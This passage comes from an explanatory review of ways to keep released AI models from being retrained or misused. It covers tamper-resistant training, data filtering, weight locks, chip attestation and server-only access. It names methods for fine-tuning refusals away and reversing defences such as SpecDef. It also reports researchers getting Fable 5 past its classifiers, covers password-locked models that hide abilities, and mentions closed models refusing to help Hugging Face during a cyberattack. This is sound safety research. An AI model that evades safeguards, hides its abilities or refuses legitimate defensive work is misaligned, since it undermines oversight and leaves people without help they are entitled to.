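The adapter restored almost everything without reducing accuracy on approved text, whereas the password sentence reduced it by about 5%. Such a small adapter can only work if the rest of the model still has nearly all of the ability. Someone who stole the model without its adapter might therefore be able to train a replacement, although Zeng and Lu did not test such attacks. They warn that their model tends to give all forbidden text the same label. If that label happened to be correct for most of the forbidden text, the model would appear to do very well on it.

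More recent work covers larger language models, but most of it controls what a model answers instead of making it fail on a type of data:

- *Locket* (2025) tries to lock individual skills that a company might sell as premium features: mathematics, writing database queries, summarising text and general knowledge. It uses three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and counts a lock as effective if the score on the locked skill is 0. A refusal also scores 0, so this measure cannot show whether the skill is still in the weights.
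- Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, calculate an upper limit on the probability that a model will produce text outside its intended subject, even if a user is trying to make it do so. A company could use this to keep a customer-service chatbot from discussing unrelated matters.
- *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a lightweight gate that rejects off-topic requests or sends them elsewhere, and that needs only examples of approved requests to learn from. It warns that such a gate could wrongly reject some groups of users more often than others.

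These methods are more useful on a company's own servers than against theft, because a thief can run the model without the gate or the output limit.

The evidence for non-transferable learning is strongest for image classifiers and BERT. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a current model, has about 15,000 times as many weights as BERT. A general-purpose model also has a wider range of approved uses than a digit reader, and the results on DomainNet suggest that protecting one ability without damaging others gets harder as the task gets more complex. But a large model might have enough capacity to avoid this damage, so the failures of small models don't show that the method would fail on large ones.

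The NTLBench paper suggests using the same methods to make language models safer, with harmless requests as the approved data and harmful ones as the forbidden data. The two kinds of request would be harder to separate than two collections of photographs, because a program's owner and a criminal may use the same words to ask about its security holes.

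## Can a released model be made hard to retrain for a forbidden purpose?

Non-transferable learning makes a model fail on forbidden data, but someone with labelled examples of that data can train the model on them. *SOPHON* reports that a model protected by the original method reached 84.4% on the forbidden images after such training, almost the same as an unprotected model (84.8%). *SOPHON* and other work therefore pursue a harder goal: a model that stays useful for approved purposes but gains little from fine-tuning on a forbidden one. Work on language models usually calls this tamper resistance. Ideally, retraining the model would cost an attacker at least as much as building a new one, and honest users could still adapt it to permitted tasks.

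### Why refusals do not last

When a model runs on its developer's servers, users can try to get past its refusals with prompts, but prompts don't change the model. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away with little work. After Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 64 harmful examples, the model scored 0.93 on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full and convincing help with harmful requests). Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the refusals of the models they tested, though less.

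A defence against retraining has to work against many combinations of training settings, because the attacker chooses the data, the number of training steps, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights). The model hardly learns if the learning rate is too low, and training ruins it if the rate is too high. A defence that holds against one combination may fail against another, and an attacker can try dozens and keep the best result.

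### Training against simulated attacks

*SOPHON*, a 2024 method for image models, prepares a model by attacking it during training:

1. Copy the model and choose a learning rate and other settings at random.
2. Fine-tune the copy on forbidden images for 50 steps. After each step, measure how well it does on other forbidden images.
3. Add up these measurements and change the original model's weights so that the copy would have done worse.
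4. Train the original model on approved images to repair the damage.
5. Repeat the whole cycle 800 times.

The third step is the difficult one because an exact answer would require working out how a small change to the starting weights affects all 50 steps of fine-tuning. *SOPHON* uses an approximation that takes less computation. It calculates which change would make the fine-tuned copy worse and applies that change to the original.

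The measure of failure also matters. Training that tries to raise the usual loss, −log p, pushes harder as the probability p of the right answer falls, and in the researchers' trials it often broke down. *SOPHON* instead lowers −log(1 − p), which is 2.3 when p is 0.9 but only 0.01 when p is 0.01, so training pushes less once the model is failing. An alternative trains the model to give every category the same probability. This needs no labels, but it blocks every kind of classification on those images, whereas *SOPHON*'s first method could, for example, block guesses about race from photographs of faces without blocking other tasks.

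The main test used a model trained on photographs from ten easily recognised categories and treated the CIFAR-10 image collection as the forbidden data. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 passes through the fine-tuning images, or about 5,000 steps.

| Starting point | Accuracy on forbidden images |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 62.7% |
| Unprotected model | 84.8% |
| Model protected by *SOPHON* | 15.2% |

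The model's accuracy on approved images fell from 99.6% before protection to 96.2% after. *SOPHON* met its goal in this test, because an attacker would have done better to start from random weights.

The attack in that test used a simple optimiser with a fixed learning rate. Optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight did much better. After 50 passes, two of them brought the protected model to 75.6% and 78.8%, which is 10 to 13 points better than training from scratch, though at about ten times the effort by the researchers' estimate. One of the two was Adam, which *SOPHON* also uses in its simulated attacks. But the simulated attacks lasted 50 steps and the real Adam attack lasted thousands, so the protective training did not cover most of it.

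### Why an independent test gave a different result

In their benchmark NTLBench, Hong and colleagues tested *SOPHON* on a different network, using CIFAR-10 and a similar image collection, STL-10. Before fine-tuning, the protected model scored 24.8% on forbidden images. Fine-tuning all its weights on a tenth of the usual amount of training data raised this to 72.9%, above the 65.7% an ordinary model scored without fine-tuning. Retraining only the last layer did not improve the protected model's score.

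The attacker had little data, so greater effort probably does not explain the difference from *SOPHON*'s own main result. More likely, the protection was poor from the start. The model scored well above the 10% expected from guessing on forbidden images, and only 69.5% on approved ones, compared with 88.2% for an ordinary model. The two collections also show mostly the same kinds of object, so the approved task required much of the knowledge that *SOPHON* was meant to make unusable. The choice of optimiser may also have contributed, since it had a large effect in *SOPHON*'s own tests.

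A failed attack is weak evidence for a defence unless the testers have tried hard to make the attack work. In NTLBench, some older methods appear to resist fine-tuning better than *SOPHON* does, although they were not designed to. The most successful attack using labelled forbidden images on the original non-transferable method reached only 37.8% accuracy on those images. But it also cut the model's accuracy on approved images from 83.9% to 23.9%, a sign that the training had gone wrong. *SOPHON* reports that fine-tuning a model protected by the same method, with other settings and another network, reached 84.4%.

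### Tamper-resistant language models

The self-destructing models that Henderson and colleagues proposed in 2022 also relied on simulated fine-tuning and were language models of the older BERT type. A later method, representation noising, trains a model to make its internal representations of harmful text look random, which should give an attacker less useful information to start from when fine-tuning.

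Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied simulated attacks to modern language models. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and then tries to minimise

a × (loss after a simulated attack) + b × (loss on ordinary text + change in internal signals on ordinary text)

The first part makes attacks fail, and the second keeps the model useful. The numbers a and b set the balance between them.

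The loss after the attack is not the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed, as it was in self-destructing models. Tamirisa and colleagues found that a model trained that way learned to make the attacker's error explode during the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. For hazardous knowledge, they instead trained the model to have high entropy after an attack:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

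Entropy is summed over every possible next token and is largest when all of them are equally likely. With two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. With this objective, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks with different data, optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes. They added some of these attacks after finding that the attacks broke earlier versions of TAR. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but are not dangerous themselves. The researchers reported that TAR withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and was far more resistant than 12 other safeguards. They assumed that an attacker could run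 only a limited number of steps, such as 500.

### What happened when others varied the attack

Other researchers soon questioned such results. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) used several case studies to warn against relying too heavily on these defences in their current state.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues retested ten earlier defences, including representation noising, which Rosati had helped develop. They fine-tuned protected versions of Llama 3.1 8B and counted the steps until the model answered 60% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, stopping after about 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps at five learning rates, which are shown as multiples of the lowest rate.

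| Learning rate | No defence | Representation noising | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 93 | not reached (46.8%) | not reached (30.7%) |
| 5 times | 30 | 40 | 126 |
| 8 times | 20 | 30 | 76 |
| 10 times | 20 | 30 | 66 |
| 30 times | 10 | 33 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR looks almost unbreakable. At the other rates, it makes the attacker do three to seven times as much work, but the total is still so small that the increase hardly matters. A developer who tested only the lowest rate would have reached the wrong conclusion about both defences.

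Hossain and colleagues searched for the best attack settings more systematically. They tried nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. For each pair of model and attack, they tested 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful version that retained at least 90% of the original model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This limit excludes models that agree to everything but have become too incompetent to help. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

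For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model without a defence. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, the average score under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and did not improve on the others. Their experiments measure whether a model refuses, so they provide little evidence about defences that remove knowledge. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, although the two larger ones they tried were about as easy to attack.

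According to a review by Casper and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite, developers of defences often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while other researchers' tests put the best defences at several hundred. Model developers have published little on the subject. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing what their models could do with their safeguards removed.

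### How far retraining can be slowed

Rosati and colleagues also asked whether a better defence of this kind could succeed. They start from a standard estimate of how many steps training needs in the worst case:

steps ≈ (L × distance)² ÷ ε²

Here, the distance is how far the weights must move to become good at the forbidden task, and ε is how close to a finished result the attacker wants to get. L measures how sharply the loss can curve. Large steps overshoot where the curve is sharp, so the learning rate can be no higher than about 1 ÷ L. Doubling L quadruples the number of steps, but raises it by only about 41% with the best method of this type under the most favourable conditions.

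A defender could try to trap the attacker in a region of weights where every small change makes the model worse at the forbidden task. *SOPHON* takes this approach. Rosati and colleagues argue that such traps are rare in large networks, hard to find, and possible to escape with known training methods. Moving the released weights farther from weights that are good for the forbidden task is also difficult, because a model trained on enormous amounts of text is already close to good weights for most tasks. The remaining option is to change the curvature of the loss surface.

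Increasing the curvature is easy. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, which are both 1. Changing a to 1,000 and b to 0.001 leaves the output the same, but a small change to b now has 1,000 times the effect. The curvature depends on the square of that effect, so it rises a millionfold. The learning rate has to fall accordingly, so the rest of the model barely learns.

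SpecDef, a method from Rosati and colleagues, enlarges some of the numbers in a few of a model's layers and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect. It takes less than 15 seconds on a model with 20 billion weights. With a multiplier of 10,000, Llama 3.1 8B broke down when retrained at any of the five reported learning rates and ended with less than 20% on the biology questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. In ordinary use, SpecDef changed the model's scores by a point or less, even with much larger multipliers.

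But someone who understands the method can reverse it. In the small example, they could multiply a and b back together. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can always shrink the inflated values by spreading them over additional layers. If a defender has inflated a value to M, then using k layers in place of one reduces it to

M^(1/k)

A multiplier M of 1,000,000 falls to 1,000 with two layers and to 100 with three, so the defender has to make M many times larger to force the attacker to add one more layer. In a test on a small model, when the multiplier rose from 100,000 to 10 million, the model the attacker had to train grew from about 4 to about 10 times the size of the protected version. Even then, training needed only 9.3 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming graphics cards have.

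The proof applies to defences that work by slowing down training, under assumptions that common network designs roughly satisfy. It doesn't rule out making retraining several times more expensive, which could stop an attacker with little skill or money. It also doesn't cover a model that never had the knowledge.

### Leaving the material out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from learning hazardous biology by filtering its training text. They first searched the text for a list of suspicious terms and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of documents. In the two-stage version, a small language model then judged the remaining documents and discarded those that seemed hazardous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage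 and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering, and saw no loss of general ability in the filtered models. They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained resistant throughout, while earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal signals when it processes harmful text.

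Rosati and colleagues' test makes filtering look less durable. At their highest learning rate, a strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* reached 61.8% on WMDP's biology questions after about 126 steps. Part of this gain may have come from learning how to take the test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46% on the full set of questions, so they used a subset that other models could not answer from the options alone. They had also stopped training their unfiltered model once it passed 50% on the full set, and a filtered model is unlikely to have learned more biology in 126 steps than that model knew. The learning rate was also higher than in the original test, which could explain some of the difference.

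Even 10,000 steps is not much protection. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $136 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the data may be a bigger obstacle. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

An attacker can also avoid retraining by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. When the relevant summary was in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, because they could still read and reason about facts they had never learned. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the documents with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. A person who has the right documents could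 also read them without the model, so the model may add little when a document already states the answer. It could add more when someone has to combine many documents.

Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general behaviour. A model can be rude, or try to help a criminal, without any specialised knowledge. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, but this gave no clear improvement over filtering alone.

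### What the defences cost honest users

SpecDef blocks fine-tuning for every purpose. A hospital could run the protected model but could not train it on its own records, so it would lose much of the benefit of having the weights. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work might limit the block to certain kinds of data.

Other defences make the model worse. The published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues applied two other defences to Llama models, and scores fell from 38–46% to 7–9%. Those models were still easy to misuse after an attack.

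Defences too weak to stop a determined attacker may still help honest users. A company that fine-tunes a model on customers' messages could accidentally damage the model's refusals if a few of those messages are harmful. Hossain and colleagues simulated something similar with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After they tuned a defence called Booster for this situation, it reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, the tuned version lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 8 points, which is a large loss for protection against an accident.

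Filtering leaves the model easy to adapt but withholds the knowledge from everyone. A vaccine researcher can partly make up for this by supplying the relevant papers in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with a closed model could keep sensitive documents in a database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. This would be a form of binding in which the missing part is information the model never learned, so someone who stole the weights would not obtain it.

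## Can a model be tied to a key, a chip or its developer's servers?

If a developer trains a model to fail outside its approved setting, a thief still gets a complete set of weights to repair. The developer can instead withhold something needed to run the model: a secret key, a chip that decrypts the weights only for approved software, or the whole model, which stays on the developer's servers.

### Locks that stay in place while the model runs

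Ordinary encryption turns a file of weights into what looks like random data, and only someone with the key can turn it back. This protects the file in storage and on the way to a customer. But chips can't normally compute with encrypted numbers, so the customer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and can then copy them.

*Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) surveys locks meant to last longer than that. Some scramble or remove a small share of the weights. The model still loads and runs, but its answers are wrong until somebody restores the original values. One such method, AdvParams, looks for the small changes to a few weights that do the most damage. Its key lists the positions of those weights and the changes made to them.

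Other locks rely on a secret change to the input. For example, a developer might train an image classifier on pictures whose pixels are shuffled in a secret order, so that it recognises only pictures shuffled the same way. If every customer uses the same order, one dishonest customer can leak it. Some developers therefore embed a different code in each customer's copy to trace leaks. However, Jiang and colleagues note that several of these schemes resist attacks poorly.

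Most locks that change the weights also stop working when someone updates the model. Suppose a lock removes 5% of the weights and the owner then fine-tunes the locked model for a new task. Training adjusts the remaining 95% to do the task without the missing weights, so the updated model no longer needs the key.

### AdaLoc

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, designed a lock called AdaLoc to survive updates. It works as follows:

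1. In each layer, add up the absolute values of each neuron's weights and rank the neurons by the total.
2. Store the weights of the top 5% as the key, and set them to zero in the copy that customers receive.
3. To update the model, train only the weights in the key and leave all the others as they are.
4. Send the new key to authorised users, who insert it into the copy they already have.

Large weights suit both purposes. They contribute most to the output, so removing them does the most damage, and they tend to change most during fine-tuning, so training them alone is often enough. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, full fine-tuning of one network reached 87.4% accuracy. Training only the 5% of neurons with the largest weights reached 88.9%, compared with 28.6% for a random 5% and 10.3% for the 5% with the smallest weights.

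The researchers then locked a network trained on handwritten digits, updated it for other kinds of image, and compared AdaLoc with three older locks. The table shows accuracy after the update.

| Lock | CIFAR-10, with key | CIFAR-10, without key | CIFAR-100, with key | CIFAR-100, without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 94.3% | 91.8% | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| NNSplitter | 94.3% | 93.4% | 87.4% | 86.2% |
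| CoreLocker | 94.3% | 80.1% | 87.4% | 76.3% |
| AdaLoc | 91.3% | 10.0% | 88.9% | 1.0% |

Without the key, AdaLoc's accuracy is no better than guessing. The accuracy of a version of BERT that sorts news articles into four subjects also fell from 87.2% to 25.3%, about the level of guessing. However, updating only the key sometimes leaves a model less accurate than full fine-tuning would. On a test of the sentiment of tweets, three language models scored 1.6 to 8.3 percentage points lower.

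Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why removing the key disables the model. They calculate an upper limit on how much the model's outputs vary, and show that locking L layers multiplies the main part of this limit by at most

(1 − 0.05)^L

This is 0.54 for 12 layers and about 0.0004 for 152 layers. But a classifier picks the category with the highest score, so its choice doesn't change if all the scores shrink equally. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the lock works than the theorem is.

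The table shows how an owner's update affects each lock. To test theft instead, Wang and colleagues gave an attacker the locked model and up to 20% of the training data. Fine-tuning recovered at most 26.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 6.1% on CIFAR-100. These results are surprisingly low, since 20% of CIFAR-10 is 10,000 labelled images, normally enough to train a small classifier from scratch to a much higher accuracy. The locked model may be a worse starting point than random weights, which would be a success for the lock, or the attack may have used poor settings. The image models in these experiments had also started from publicly available weights, so a real attacker could have fine-tuned those instead.

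The researchers didn't test attacks that exploit how the key is chosen. A thief can see which weights are missing, because they are zero, and knows that they were the largest in their layers. The researchers also didn't test models that generate text or images, where they suspect that abilities may be spread more widely across the weights.

The key can also be large. For a model with a trillion weights, 5% is 50 billion weights, or 25 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A thief with a connection of 1 gigabit per second could copy that in less than four minutes.

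### Password-locked language models

A developer could also train a language model to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such password-locked models to find out whether testers can uncover hidden abilities. Without the password, the models imitated a much weaker model.

Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability, and training on examples of one hidden skill often restored others. When there were no good examples but the model's answers could be graded, reinforcement learning worked in many cases, though less reliably.

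A password may therefore keep an ability from customers who can only send prompts, but it gives little protection once somebody has the weights. These models were test cases for evaluators, and a lock built to resist fine-tuning might do better. However, other researchers have usually defeated tamper-resistant training within a few hundred steps, so there is little reason to expect a large improvement. AdaLoc has an advantage because it removes some of the weights from the file, whereas a password-locked model still contains everything needed for the locked ability.

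### Asking permission for every request

With most keys, the owner loses control once a customer unlocks the model. *OML* aims for a stricter system, in which people run a model on their own computers but need the owner's permission for each request. The user's computer sends the owner a short code calculated from the input. If the owner approves, the owner returns a token that works only for that input. A hospital could then keep its patients' records private while paying for each use.

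A user who has the whole program can delete any check in the software around the model. *OML* therefore calls for mixing the check so thoroughly into the model's calculations that removing it would also destroy the ability. The paper proves that this is possible in principle with indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker way of hiding a program's workings than the ideal one Barak and colleagues ruled out. *OML* treats this method as an ideal to approximate, not a tool for today's models.

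Even if a model were perfectly locked to a key, chip or server, customers could still use its answers to copy it. *OML* shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the number of authorised answers needed to copy a model grows with the model's complexity and with 1 ÷ ε², where ε is the error the copier will accept. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many answers. To make copying harder, an owner has to limit how many answers each customer gets.

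Fully homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers, so the user would never receive readable weights. But according to *OML*, it makes calculations roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. An answer that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

The version that the researchers actually built, OML 1.0, gives up on preventing unauthorised use and tries to detect it. The owner fine-tunes the model to give a particular secret response to each of many secret prompts, called fingerprints. Companies that host the model put down a deposit and promise to report every use. Inspectors then send fingerprints to the companies' public services. If the secret response comes back and the company has not reported the request, it loses its deposit. If a company hides a share α of its requests, the probability of catching it with n fingerprints is

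1 − (1 − α)^n

Testing with 50 fingerprints gives a 99.5% chance of catching a company that hides 10% of requests. The researchers could embed about 1,000 fingerprints in a 7-billion-weight model with little loss of performance, and at least half typically survived ordinary fine-tuning. This method could work against a company that sells access to the model, but not against someone who runs a stolen copy in private, because no inspector can send that copy a prompt.

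### Chips that check before they decrypt

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that keeps the computer's owner and other programs from reading the data of a program running inside it. The chip can prove what is running there through attestation, which means signing a statement about its software with a private key that only the chip holds. A developer can use both to release the key that decrypts a model only to an approved chip.

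Suppose a hospital licenses a model and wants to run it on its own server. The details depend on the chip, but loading the model could go like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the hospital, which can't yet use it.
2. The server starts the approved software in the protected area. The chip calculates a measurement of this software, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program.
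3. The developer's computer sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number together with the measurement, so nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. The developer's computer checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the measurement matches the approved software.
5. If both checks succeed, it sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can read.
6. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts the model. Hospital staff can send requests and read answers, but they never see the weights.

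In the arrangement *OML* describes, the protected software also checks that the owner has permitted each request. Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it has security holes or whether its users are honest.

Protected areas used to be too small and slow for large models. According to Jiang and colleagues, running an entire model in the protected area of an ordinary processor could take up to 50 times as long. So engineers often protected only a few layers, or built the model from a public part that ran outside and small private parts that ran inside. Newer AI chips have their own protected areas. Wang and colleagues mention Google's Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models in protected environments on the company's AI chips.

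Cloud customers commonly use such environments to hide their data from the company that owns the computers. Tying a model to a chip reverses these roles, because the hospital owns the machine that is supposed to hide a secret from it. Somebody there could open the case, attach instruments and spend months trying to extract the secret. In 2025, for example, the TEE.fail attack extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments with a cheap device placed between the processor and its memory.

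Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which James Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2025, would add stronger physical protection. A separate processor would monitor an AI chip's use and enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run or a ban on running unapproved models. A secure enclosure around the chip and processor is meant to detect or resist tampering. The rules could be updated, and outsiders could inspect the design. Petrie and colleagues describe a plan for the device, not a finished product. All of the guarantees depend on the enclosure, because someone who could open it unnoticed might disable the processor or read its keys. The design would also not cover chips that people already own.

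### Structured access

A developer that keeps the model on its own servers doesn't have to protect a copy on anyone else's computer. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains the reasoning for this arrangement by describing a model as both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Publishing the weights gives people both, but a developer can offer the tool alone by running the model as a service on its own servers.

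Shevlane argues that releasing only part of the information doesn't work as a compromise. When Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT, they left out the code that produces its text because they worried about offensive answers. Anyone who found a substitute online could use the chatbot for anything, while everyone else couldn't use it at all. No selection of information would have allowed only the harmless uses.

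Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use a model and for what. Developers can build them into the model, for example by training it to refuse certain requests, or into the procedure for granting access, for example by checking applicants, limiting the number of requests and closing accounts. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from changing the model or building their own version without those restrictions. Shevlane thinks both kinds are possible on a user's own computer, with methods such as encrypted weights, but considers servers much better suited to them. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can see how people use it, change the rules and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

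One objection is that this gives AI companies a lot of power over everyone else. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. A central organisation could also host models from many developers, which would help university groups that can't afford to run a service. Shevlane also doubts that publishing a model always spreads power. For example, an employee can't use workplace surveillance software on the boss, even if anyone can download it. But until outside rules exist, the developer decides who gets access.

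### Differential access for cyber defenders

Deciding who gets access is especially hard in cybersecurity, because defenders need much the same abilities as attackers. Differential access, a strategy from 2025, is meant to give defenders an advantage. If a developer withholds a model from everyone, attackers may still get similar abilities from open-weight models or by theft, while defenders go without.

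The strategy has three levels. Developers should promote low-risk tools, for instance by offering them free to companies that protect power grids. They should offer riskier tools to defenders they have vetted, and monitor their use. The most dangerous abilities should be off limits by default, with exceptions for a few defenders. A defender's priority depends on how much others rely on it and how securely it can handle the tool. In the strictest version, outsiders get no access to the model, and its operator uses it to test their defences for them.

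### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 resembled the strictest level. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic argued that similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would misuse them, and that defenders needed time to find and fix flaws first.

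Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations. A flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix, so the number found overstates how much safer the software had become.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted release, Anthropic launched a public version, Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how quickly the company had moved from saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 but different safeguards, including classifiers that recognise dangerous requests about hacking and pass them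 to the weaker Opus 4.8. This arrangement only works on a server, since anyone with the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

Three days later, the US government banned Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company shut off both completely. It did so because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that its own weaker models, and some from other companies, could do the same. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests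 more often. The government lifted the ban on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day.

The episode shows how completely a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its servers. The disadvantage is that honest customers lost the model for more than two weeks because of a problem they had not caused.

Since then, Anthropic has added finer distinctions between users, with three levels of access for security professionals, introduced in October, and a programme for biologists. *Project Glasswing*'s original members moved to a level called Specialized Access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest restricted model is available only to organisations Anthropic has vetted, and by default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to check for misuse. Some defenders may not want to share details of their weaknesses with another company for that long, so Anthropic is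 preparing a system that checks for misuse using data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

Vetting takes time that a defender under attack may not have. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, suffered a cyberattack, closed models refused to help with its defence because of their safeguards. Hugging Face turned to GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

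### Comparing keys, chips and servers

The table compares the three forms of binding from the point of view of a developer that wants to keep control of its model.

| | Key | Chip | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief lacks | The missing weights or the secret input | The key that decrypts the weights | All the weights |
| Who must be trustworthy | Everyone who holds the key | The chip's maker and anyone with physical access to it | The developer, its staff and its hosting companies |
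| What one leak costs | The key unlocks every copy of that version | The decrypted weights run on any suitable chip | A leaked account gives answers until the developer closes it, but leaked weights give everything |
| Whether the developer can withdraw access | Only by withholding future keys | The next time the chip asks for a key | Immediately |

The worst leak is the same in all three cases, because anyone can use working weights posted on a public website. The arrangements differ in how many places the weights could leak from. Suppose a company licenses a chip-locked model to 200 hospitals, and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If a developer instead runs the model in two data centres, each with the same 1% chance, the figure is about 2%. The 1% is invented, and a large developer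 is a more attractive target than a hospital, but giving the model to more sites makes it harder to protect.

Making a chip's access revocable can also disrupt legitimate use. If the chip needs a new key every day, the developer can cut off a dishonest customer within a day, but the hospital's model stops working if the connection is down for longer. If the key lasts a year, short interruptions don't affect the hospital, but a customer who misuses the model can keep running it for up to a year.

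Developers can combine these protections. AdaLoc is designed to keep its key in a trusted execution environment, and a company can use such environments on its own servers to protect the weights from its employees. None of these protections stops an approved customer from training another model on the original model's answers. Preventing that requires limits on accounts and other defences against distillation.

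### How long exclusive access lasts

Even a strong lock on a model loses most of its value once anyone can download an equally capable one. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Raschka calculated this by finding, for each open-weight model, the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on a fixed set of tests. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. It grows by a day each day until the next good open-weight model appears, so its size depends partly on when someone measures it.

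Other estimates are similar. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open models, found a gap of about 4.4 months in September. The estimate uses data from METR, a research nonprofit that rates a model by how long people need to do the tasks it can complete half the time.

The gap is larger for hacking. Epoch AI estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months. That would put the best open-weight models of mid-October level with the best closed models of mid-March to mid-April, around the time Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its partners. The estimate is too rough to show whether any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview. But it suggests that defenders who get a new hacking ability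 first have about half a year before others can download something similar. That may be enough time to fix a web browser that updates itself, but not hospital equipment that nobody has updated for years.

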